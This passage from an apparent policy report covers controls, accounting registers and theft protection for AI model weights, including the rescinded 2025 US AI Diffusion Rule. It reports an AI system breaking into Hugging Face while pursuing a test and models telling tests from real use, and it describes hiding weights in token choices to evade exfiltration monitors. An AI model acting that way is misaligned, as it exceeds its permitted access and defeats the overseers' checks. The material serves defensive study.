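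OpenAI's summary of Astra's capabilities has no nuclear category. A model's advice probably matters less for nuclear weapons, because they need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to obtain. Secrecy also makes it hard for outside testers to publish their findings. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, propose a method for assessing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Until there is comparable evidence for each field, a government could better defend controls on weights by citing the biological risk alone.

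### Should a test result trigger legal duties?

The main argument for a capability trigger is that a good test would measure what a model could be used for, which is partly how Resolution 1540 defines related materials. The trigger could cover a small genome model that a compute threshold would miss, and exempt a large language model that posed little risk. Leading developers already run such tests. Bloomfield and colleagues add that export liability could encourage companies to test more carefully, since a developer might be responsible if its model gave controlled information to foreign users.

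But developers designed these tests to guide their own precautions, and breaking export law can lead to prison. Astra scored either 63% or 90% on practical knowledge, depending on how OpenAI counted refusals, and the threshold was 80%. A court would need a rule for choosing between those numbers. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but complained that the company had not made clear what score would have changed its decision.

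A low score may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more time or further training could reveal more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable and get it to provide help it would otherwise refuse. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

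The developer usually does the testing, and it has the most to lose from a positive result. In an outside review of the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments. US law makes independent testing harder because many of the leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and showing them controlled biological information can require a licence even inside the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues say a licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing within weeks. Citizens of many allied countries are exempt for some civilian biological technology, but not for information under the stricter military rules.

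Company thresholds also change. Google DeepMind published four versions of its safety framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The latest added a set of earlier warning levels, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records a change to the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. If a law referred to a company's threshold, the company could change its legal duties by editing a policy document.

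The most serious problem is timing. If the law protected weights only after tests showed the model was dangerous, they would be unprotected during testing, because nobody can fully test a model until its weights exist.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would therefore make compute the main trigger and use tests to adjust the threshold over time. That makes sense because the paper proposes a mechanism for pausing AI development, which has to work before a dangerous model exists. Controls on weights can give tests a larger role. Crossing a compute threshold, or training mainly on biological sequences, could oblige the developer to secure the weights and have the model tested. A government body would then decide whether the controls should continue, so the developer would not have to guess the legal effect of a test score.

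### Naming the models

The government could publish its decision by naming the model on a list. Exporters would then know clearly which models are covered, and a prosecutor would mainly have to show that the file was a listed model. But officials can only list models they know about, and developers often use new models internally before announcing them. Foreign developers might refuse to submit theirs for testing.

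Product names are also an unreliable way to identify covered weights. The June 2026 directive named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 had followed by November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the 5.2 versions also share one model. A list with only the June names would have missed the later versions, which Anthropic considered at least as capable overall.

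An entry could instead identify the file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. That would prevent disputes about branding, but changing a single weight would change the hash.

### Fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions

People routinely alter weights, so a definition that covered only the original file would be easy to evade. They can fine-tune a model or merge it with related models, often by averaging the weights. They can also compress it by removing some weights or storing them less precisely, which might shrink a two-terabyte file to half a terabyte. Through distillation, they can train a new model on the original's outputs without copying any of its weights.

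Compute thresholds work poorly for all of these. For example, fine-tuning the 300-billion-parameter model from the earlier illustration on 10 million tokens of virology takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one six-millionth of the original training. One treaty proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit for such later training, but that limit is 10²³ operations, more than 5,000 times what this example uses.

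Distillation takes more compute but can still stay well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens generated by the larger model. Training takes 9 × 10²³ operations, and generating the tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴. Even if the law counted both, the total would be about 1/26 of the threshold.

A derivative clause would therefore have to follow where a model came from, as well as its size. It would need to say at least that:

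- covered weights stay covered after fine-tuning, merging, compression or conversion to another format, however many times this happens;
- a merged model is covered if any of the models that went into it was covered;
- a file containing only the changes to covered weights is itself covered, because a user can combine it with the original;
- a model that was not covered becomes covered if later training makes it weapons-capable;
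- the owner can have a derivative released from control by showing that it is no longer weapons-capable.

Without a way to release derivatives from the controls, a version of a covered model cut down to schedule hospital appointments would remain a weapons-related item forever. But the owner should have to prove more than the model's refusal to answer dangerous questions. Testers would need to try to restore the lost ability through fine-tuning, since a buyer could do the same.

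Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, needs a separate rule. A rule covering every model trained on a covered model's outputs would include models that had learned only to answer tax questions. It could also cover much of the industry, because AI-written text is now common on the web and ends up in training data. A narrower rule could require a capability test when a developer knowingly trains on a covered model's answers about biology or chemistry. Officials can often recognise a fine-tuned or compressed copy by comparing its weights with the original's, but a distilled model has its own weights, so enforcement would depend on the developer's records.

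## What did the US rule of January 2025 require, and why was it withdrawn?

US officials had to settle many of these definitional questions when they wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed-weight models to any country, and made licences hard to get for most of the world. It measured models by training compute, exempted all published weights, and released closed models from control once open-weight models had caught up with them. The rule is an example of how a government might design such a control, but no company ever had to comply with it, so it doesn't show how well the control would work.

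### Why the government wanted to control weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on civilian goods with military uses, issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule's 41 pages deal with chips. The official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes two ways a government or group without a leading model could get one: training its own, which takes thousands of advanced chips, or obtaining finished weights. BIS therefore decided to control both the chips and the weights.

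The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule partly because of concerns about weapons. US intelligence agencies had assessed in 2024 that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and helps users fix mistakes. It also warned that a terrorist organisation with an advanced model's weights might have permanent access to the model's full abilities. But the rule was aimed mainly at China and other states under US arms embargoes, and BIS also wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

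### Which weights needed a licence

The new control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns in training, including biases. Operations included those in the first stage of training and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and select data. BIS counted them in its worked example with the standard formula given earlier.

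BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. It expected the next generation of models to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. It described compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures.

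The entry also covered distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data toward the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

This would have changed the result for the distilled model described earlier. Training it and generating its data took only about 1/26 of the threshold, but training the larger model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. With those operations included, the distilled model would have needed a licence, regardless of what the data was about.

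### The two exclusions

The entry did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that, for now, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It gave small research groups that study AI safety and small companies that build translation tools as examples of those who benefit.

Models derived from published weights were also exempt, unless the developer's additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of another figure that could change, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵.) The exemption would not have stopped anyone from adapting an open model for weapons work, because it allowed more than a million times as many operations as the virology fine-tuning in the earlier illustration.

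The movable figure came from the other exclusion, which exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download. The entry compared models indirectly, by the number of operations used in training. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than the estimated number a developer would need to match the most advanced published model using the most efficient published methods. A combination of widely used benchmarks determined which published model was the most advanced.

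The threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or this estimate, whichever was higher. Suppose company A has trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and company B has trained one with 5 × 10²⁶, and both are controlled. A Chinese developer then publishes a strong model, and US officials estimate that matching it would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That raises the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶, so company A's model becomes exempt. Company B's model stays controlled until someone publishes a model that would take more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The Chinese release also raises the allowance for further training of open models from 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to 7.5 × 10²⁵.

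The threshold could only rise, because BIS specified that better training methods would not lower the estimate. A developer could classify its own model using government guidance or ask BIS to classify it.

This method could exempt the wrong models. BIS acknowledged that closed-model developers had private techniques that made models more capable with the same compute, so Company A's model might still be well ahead of the Chinese one when it became exempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models lead open ones by less than a year. If so, the entry would probably have covered many models for only about that long.

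### Who could receive covered weights

Companies needed a licence to export covered weights from the United States, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. Officials would treat applications differently depending on where the recipient and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it.

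| Group | Members | Applications for recipients based there | Storage there by US or listed-country companies without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed countries | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, the UK and Taiwan | Presumption of approval | Allowed in a secure facility |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including Poland, India, Israel and Singapore | Presumption of denial | Allowed in a secure facility |
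| Embargoed group | Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial | Not allowed |

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that the middle group included members of NATO and the European Union. In the US government's view, the countries in this group had not yet adopted controls like those of the listed countries. They could still buy advanced chips up to a quota, but there was no such allowance for weights, and a Polish company faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one.

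Companies from the listed countries could usually avoid applying for a licence by using License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). According to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the regulation in the online archive AGORA, the recipient and its parent had to be based in a listed country, and the weights had to stay outside the embargoed countries, in a facility that met the rule's security standards. Companies from listed countries could also share covered weights with their own permanent foreign staff without a licence.

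Three cases show how the rule would have worked. Suppose a US developer has trained a closed model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and no open model comes close to it.

**Its own data centre in Japan.** Copying the weights to Japan is an export, so the licence requirement applies. But the recipient is part of a US company, so the developer can use the exception without applying for a licence. Gibson Dunn describes the listed countries as having generally unrestricted access to weights. The wording of the exception seems to require a secure facility even in Japan, although companies had until January 2026 to meet the standards.

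The same exception applies to the developer's own data centre in Poland, because the exception depends on where the company is headquartered and Poland is not embargoed. The developer can keep the weights in Warsaw and serve Polish customers from there.

**A Polish cloud company** wants its own copy of the model to run for local hospitals. It cannot use the exception because its headquarters are in Poland, so the developer has to apply for a licence and should expect a refusal. Sending the copy to the company's office in Germany would not help. However, the developer could publish the weights openly without a licence, and the company could then download them.

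### Services and fine-tuning abroad

The hospitals could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule controlled where the file was and who held it, not use of the model. BIS set conditions for data-centre operators that wanted advance approval to receive large numbers of chips. These conditions did not prohibit offering access to a model through a programming interface, the channel that lets other software send it requests, unless the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computers at home. In the rule's introduction, BIS wrote more generally that the rule put no new restrictions on such access.

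The same conditions barred approved operators from training covered models outside the listed countries, but allowed them to fine-tune a covered model there if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. This allowance did not exempt the resulting weights from control. For the model in the three cases, the limit came to 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than the entry's threshold for an entire model.

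### Foreign developers and cloud companies

US export law can also apply to goods made abroad with American technology, through foreign-direct-product rules. BIS wrote one for weights. It treated advanced chips and servers as major components of a factory and the weights as its product. Suppose a French company used US-controlled chips in France to train a closed model above the threshold. It would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a company in Brazil, even if no American had worked on them. Fine-tuning the model later on other chips would not have removed this requirement.

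Gibson Dunn called the scope of this provision "breathtaking". Most advanced chips depend on some US technology, so few closed models above the threshold anywhere in the world would have fallen outside it. The firm doubted that the United States could enforce it, since foreign developers might never hear of it or refuse to accept US authority. It added that BIS had arguably been writing such rules faster than it could enforce them abroad.

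BIS warned cloud companies in the United States about foreign-owned customers that might export model weights. For example, the US subsidiary of an Indian company could rent computers in Texas to train a covered model, receive the finished weights there, and send them to India the same day. BIS added this situation to its published list of red flags, which are signs that a business should look more closely at a customer. It expected the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If the cloud company did nothing and the weights were exported illegally, BIS might treat it as having aided the violation.

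### How the rule ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. President Trump took office a week after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, and one of his early executive orders allowed the Commerce Department to postpone it. The law firm Gibson Dunn still thought companies should start preparing, because concern about China had not changed with the administration and it expected enough of the rule to survive. BIS received 67 public comments on the rule.

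On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. A commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, records that BIS also promised a replacement. The firm's note on the announcement, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, points out that BIS had not addressed what would happen to the controls on weights, which might disappear or return in another form. The announcement coincided with Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates, where the two countries unveiled a large AI data-centre project that would reportedly use hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

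Critics argued that the restrictions were too broad. According to Morrison Foerster, they feared the rule would weaken US companies in foreign markets, and that competitors would fill the gap and eventually match American technology. US partners and allies also protested. Morrison Foerster thought BIS had apparently accepted the critics' case, at least for the time being.

BIS had tried to answer such complaints in the rule itself. It said that the controls would not affect the vast majority of AI technology, that foreign customers could still use the most advanced models through services, and that foreign data-centre operators could apply for approved status. It defended the worldwide requirement by saying that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It argued that the danger was greater with weights because anyone who stole them could copy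 them and send them anywhere immediately.

The commercial objections are much stronger for chips than for weights. Refusing a chip licence blocks a sale, but developers of leading closed models mostly sell access and keep the weights, and the rule did not restrict that business. The control on weights would mainly have affected developers that wanted local partners to host their models in the middle group of countries, and those partners. Its direct cost would probably have been modest, although it could have offended allied governments whose companies BIS did not trust with a copy of the weights.

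The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the regulations implementing the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips and remote computing, which also confirmed that the agency had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that ECCN 4E091 was among the provisions removed. Two measures on chips survived: an exception for manufacturers and the worldwide reach of the foreign-direct-product rule for chips.

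The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides companies based in embargoed countries with significant computing. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the government's new official term for AI. BIS's summary of the changes includes no new control on weights.

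### From rival states to non-state actors

BIS designed the rule mostly to keep powerful models from rival governments. Resolution 1540 aims to keep weapons from non-state actors, and several of the rule's main features would not serve that purpose well.

The location of a company's headquarters is a reasonable clue to the risk from a foreign government, which can order companies on its territory to hand over a file. It is a much weaker clue to the risk of terrorism. Aum Shinrikyo, the religious group that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was based in Japan, one of the listed countries. A front company for such a group could have received covered weights without a licence if it had a secure enough data centre and the exporter did not know its plans, while a hospital in Warsaw would have faced a presumption of denial because Poland was not listed.

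The exclusion for closed models that open ones had overtaken also makes most sense in a race between states. A government that wants to stay ahead has little reason to guard a model that its rivals can already match, but a terrorist group needs only a model that is good enough, even if better ones exist. Guarding a closed model does achieve little against anyone if an open one gives the same help with weapons. However, BIS set the line using general benchmarks instead of comparing that help, so a closed model that was mediocre at coding and mathematics but excellent at virology could have escaped the controls.

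BIS also wrote the rule as an export control, so it did not require a developer in California to check American buyers or to guard weights kept in the United States, as Resolution 1540's duty to secure would. The official reasons for the entry also fit the resolution poorly. BIS listed "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism", but under US export rules the anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, not to terrorist groups. BIS did not use the control list's existing categories for chemical, biological and nuclear proliferation.

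The November 2026 rule is even less suited to stopping a small group. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of about 25 H100 chips, but the new licence requirement starts at roughly 760. It also covers only computing for companies from embargoed countries. The older catch-all controls are more relevant, but they could apply to a weights file only when the exporter has reason to suspect the recipient.

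A government could reuse other parts of the 2025 rule regardless of who the adversary is, including the definition of parameters, the method of counting distillation, and the questions for cloud customers. It could also keep the distinction between holding a model's weights and using the model as a service, which would let most foreign customers carry on as before.

Licensing does little to prevent theft, so the rule relied on security standards for the facilities that stored weights abroad. BIS also required approved data-centre operators to report the number of advanced chips at each facility twice a year, but the conditions did not require a similar count of the copies of a model's weights.

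## How could a state account for a file that can be copied?

Counting chips shows whether any are missing, but counting copies of a weights file doesn't reveal a theft, because the thief leaves the original behind. Accounting for covered weights would therefore require a different method from the one states use for uranium. The closest precedent is probably the way laboratories track pathogens, by registering who holds them, where, and who may handle them. A register of weights could expose careless custodians and forgotten copies, but it would rarely reveal a theft.

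### How nuclear accounting detects a loss

Nuclear accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), a guide for governments from the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out the steps. A plant operator measures the nuclear material in a defined area, adds whatever arrives afterwards and subtracts whatever leaves. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. At the end of the period the operator measures again, and any difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

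MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. Its book inventory is 530 kg. If staff can find only 528 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg.

How alarming it is to find material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the material's form. Staff can count sealed fuel rods, so their MUF should be zero. According to the US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted for*, any other figure points to a problem to investigate, such as a bookkeeping mistake. A plant that handles powders or liquids will always have some MUF because its measurements are imprecise, so inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too big for imprecision to explain. MUF estimates how much material someone could have diverted, but the IAEA cautions that it does not prove diversion.

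Shipments get a similar check. The receiving plant compares its own measurement with the sender's figure, so a loss on the way should show up as a difference.

### Why the balance fails for weights

Nuclear material accounting relies on conservation of mass, because uranium that has been moved elsewhere is no longer in the plant. Copying model weights leaves the original in place. If a developer has ten registered copies and a thief duplicates one, the developer still has ten, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. A legitimate transfer doesn't balance either, since the recipient gains a copy without the sender losing one. The recipient can confirm that the file arrived intact, but not that nobody copied it on the way. Duplicating a two-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes.

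Even legitimate copies are hard to count. A data centre runs a model by loading its weights into the memory of its chips. A two-terabyte model needs roughly 25 Nvidia H100 chips per copy, so a site with 10,000 of them could hold 400 working copies, which its software would start and stop as demand changed. Developers also save snapshots during training, and the late ones may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A sensible rule would count stored files, including snapshots, and record which machines may run the model, but would not count every working copy in memory.

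The IAEA treats accounting as the fundamental safeguard for nuclear material, with containment and surveillance as complements. Safeguards for weights would have to rely mainly on containment and surveillance, with accounting as a complement.

### How laboratories account for things that multiply

Pathogens pose a similar problem, since a thief can grow more anthrax from a single drop of culture, but Resolution 1540 still covers them. UNICRI's *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of the UN journal 1540 Compass, applies the accounting duty to biological materials as well as nuclear and chemical ones. "Appropriate effective measures" can therefore include measures that might miss some thefts, which removes one legal objection to covering weights.

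Pathogen controls rely more on registration than on counting. Laboratories count vials, but the number of bacteria in each one means little. Under US rules for the most dangerous pathogens, a laboratory must register before it may hold them, the government screens the people with access, and officials approve each transfer in advance. The 1540 Committee's matrix reflects the same approach. According to UNICRI, its headings include personnel reliability and the licensing of installations and users.

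Much of this would carry over to weights, and some of it would be easier. Only a few companies train leading models, whereas many laboratories work with pathogens. Computers can log every access automatically, and an auditor can confirm a file's identity without culturing a sample.

But the laboratory system also relies on pathogens being hard to copy. Growing one takes skill, equipment and time, and a neglected culture dies. A copy of a file is perfect, keeps indefinitely, and takes no skill to duplicate. A thief also has to get into the laboratory, or know someone who can, while an intruder may reach weights over a network from another continent. Registering places and people therefore protects weights less than it protects anthrax.

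### What a register would contain

A register of covered weights would need at least the following entries.

| Entry | What the developer would record |
|---|---|
| Model identity | Name, version, training date and any model it was derived from |
| Digital fingerprint | The hash of each stored file |
| Copies and sites | Each authorised copy, including backups, and the machines that hold it |
| Custodians | The company and person responsible at each site, and everyone who may open or move the file |
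| Access events | Which person or program read the file, when, why, and how much of it |
| Transfers | Sender, recipient, date, any licence, and confirmation that the hashes match |
| Deletions | Which copy, who deleted it, and who checked |

The state could hold only records of identities, sites, custodians and transfers, and inspect the access logs at the developer's premises. Nuclear operators similarly keep detailed records on site and send summary reports to the state, which passes them to the IAEA. This division would suit weights because a central database showing where every copy is and who can open it would be very useful to a thief.

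### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a developer trains a covered model in Oregon and runs it from its own sites in Virginia and Ireland. Partners in Japan, Germany and Canada host it for local customers. After three months an auditor scans the storage at all six places for files whose hash matches the registered one.

| Holder | Copies on 1 January | Added | Deleted | Register on 31 March | Scan on 31 March |
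|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Virginia | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ireland | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Japanese partner | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| German partner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Canadian partner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **2** | **1** | **12** | **13** |

The totals differ by only one, but three holders have discrepancies. In Oregon, an engineer may have made a copy for an experiment and forgotten it. The German partner reported deleting a copy, but either it never did or an automatic backup later restored it. The Japanese case is more worrying, because the missing copy may be on a machine that the auditor didn't scan. If the German partner had deleted its copy as reported, both totals would have been 12, because the errors in Oregon and Japan would have cancelled out. The auditor therefore has to compare the figures holder by holder.

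Suppose an intruder copied the file from Virginia in February. The register and the scan both show two copies there, so the reconciliation reveals no discrepancy. It would also miss a compressed copy made by the Canadian partner, or any copy on a computer that wasn't scanned.

The site has a better chance of catching the intruder through its access log, which might show that an account that normally reads a few megabytes read two terabytes one night. An unexplained read is perhaps the nearest equivalent to "material unaccounted for" (MUF) in nuclear safeguards, since it suggests how much someone could have taken but doesn't prove that they took it. However, an intruder with administrator rights could erase the entry, so the site would have to send its logs to a separate system that its own administrators couldn't edit.

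If the weights later turned up online, the register would at least give investigators a list of places to start. The developer could narrow the list by slightly altering a few weights in each partner's copy and registering each copy's hash. A thief could remove these marks by altering the file again.

### When the fingerprint no longer matches

A hash can show that two files are identical but not that they are similar, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Suppose someone compresses a model by rounding all its weights, so that 0.1372 is stored as 0.14. The model may behave almost as before, but its hash will be completely different. Fine-tuning also changes the hash because it slightly changes many of the weights. Splitting the file in two or encrypting it changes the hash too, even though the weights stay the same.

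An honest developer can account for new versions by registering each one along with its parent, which controls on derivative models would require anyway. An auditor can often recognise an unregistered version by comparing its weights with the original's, but must first find the file and be able to read it. Scanning for hashes can help find copies that a developer forgot to register, but it is nearly useless for finding a copy that someone is hiding.

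### Checking where the weights are

An inspector would also want evidence that didn't come from the developer's own records. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways for governments to check each other's AI activities. Some are simple, such as having inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. To monitor every running copy of a model, they suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. This would work only if nobody had already taken a copy out.

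Scher and Thiergart also discuss secure hardware that could confirm which weights a machine has loaded. An inspector could use it to check that a hosting partner was running the registered model, but not to learn what was on other machines. They think existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state, and most of the methods they describe need years of research. Progress since then seems limited. *AI Security Priorities* still lists protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important things for the field to develop.

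Another proposal comes closer to true material accounting. A data centre would keep a registry of its chips' work, and a verifier would re-run some of the declared work to check the registry. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. Chip-hours can be balanced in a way that copies can't, because a chip can't spend the same hour on two jobs. But a large training run uses thousands of chips for months, whereas running a stolen two-terabyte model takes about 25 chips. That is 0.25% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre, so the accounts would have to be almost perfect to expose it. They also wouldn't cover a thief using computers elsewhere.

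### Checking what leaves the server

Inspectors could also examine outgoing traffic. A server that runs a model has to send answers to users, and an attacker who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights file in those answers. Language models usually choose each token partly at random from several plausible ones. The attacker can use these choices to encode data, for instance by using "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, and the answer will still read normally.

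*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check based on the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. A second, trusted computer reruns the prompt with the same seed and compares the tokens. They should nearly always match, but tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic cause some innocent mismatches, and an attacker can pass off altered tokens as these.

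The researchers estimated that, on a model with 30 billion parameters, their check would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. In their example, a server group sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, so a thief could get at most about 5 gigabytes a day. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. That delay could be long enough for the developer to notice, or for the model to lose much of its value. But a thief who first compressed the file to a quarter of its size would need only about 50 days.

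Innocent mismatches make it hard to decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models and found at least one innocent mismatch in 41% to 87% of responses. Their monitor therefore accumulates evidence over many responses and gives more weight to mismatches where the expected token was a clear winner, because rounding differences mostly affect near-ties. The researchers set it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the prompts, model and equipment stay similar to those used for calibration.

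The monitor caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed could change only near-ties, and detection then varied by model. On one model, the monitor always caught a leak of about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On another, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within the 250 responses tested.

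Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 detector, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed every attacker who lacked the seed and raised false alarms on all the harmless traffic used for comparison. The test was somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to turn their classifications into an alarm. Still, the result suggests that Rinberg and colleagues' 200-day figure describes a limit on leakage more than a working alarm system.

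At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a two-terabyte file would take about 530 trillion tokens, so the undetected attack is a poor way to steal a whole model. It is much better suited to stealing something small, such as a password or an encryption key. A 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, and it might unlock a backup that the thief had obtained by another route. Checking the model's answers does not prevent the theft of that backup.

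### What the AI Diffusion Rule counted

The AI Diffusion Rule required detailed chip reports twice a year. According to the copy in AGORA, approved data-centre operators had to list the chips they had bought, transferred and installed, and explain any reductions through loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. Manufacturers that used a separate licence exception had to track controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and update their records at least every six months. These duties closely resemble a nuclear material balance, and they make sense for chips for the same reason that a balance makes sense for nuclear material.

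The rule did not require such a count of weights, although one provision called for a "current inventory of eligible items received" from operators. In context, "items" seems to mean chips and related goods. Even on a broader reading, the inventory would have covered only what an operator received, not copies made afterwards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November 2026 rule also requires reports on chips sent to US-owned companies in five countries.

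The 2025 rule contained parts of a register. Approved operators had to store covered weights on dedicated devices, log how people used their AI systems, keep compliance records for five years and show them to officials on request. An official might have learned from those records who had used a model at a particular site, but the rule provided no list of authorised copies to check the records against.

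## What would it take to keep weights from being stolen?

A register of covered weights would rarely reveal a theft, so meeting Resolution 1540's duties to secure and physically protect them mostly means preventing theft. Developers know roughly how to stop criminals and terrorist groups from stealing weights, although the measures cost money and slow their researchers down. Nobody has yet shown how to stop the most capable governments from stealing the weights of a model that the public can use. Current laws require leading developers to plan for theft, but largely let them decide how strong their defences should be.

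### Thefts, leaks and breaches so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but developers had already lost control of weights in other ways. RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began giving it to researchers who applied for access. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks apparently came from people who had permission to hold the weights, so better security at the developers' own data centres would not have prevented them.

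The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. The company discovered a first break-in on 6 October and traced it to a financially motivated criminal group, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Later that month, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Yang Liang (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for a Chinese technology news site, says that the intruders had access to unfinished model weights, but that the group was after access credentials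 it could resell to people who wanted to use AI services at someone else's expense. None of these reports links the files to a weapons-capable model.

In July 2026 an AI system working on its own broke into part of the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that public models were tampered with. OpenAI then announced that its models were responsible and had been trying to solve an internal test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Nobody lost any secret weights, but developers now have to count AI models among the possible intruders.

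The short public record is a poor guide to theft by governments. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* consistently reported that states were targeting American AI. The record is probably a better guide to theft by criminals, who would be more likely to sell a stolen model or boast about it.

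### Few copies and few people

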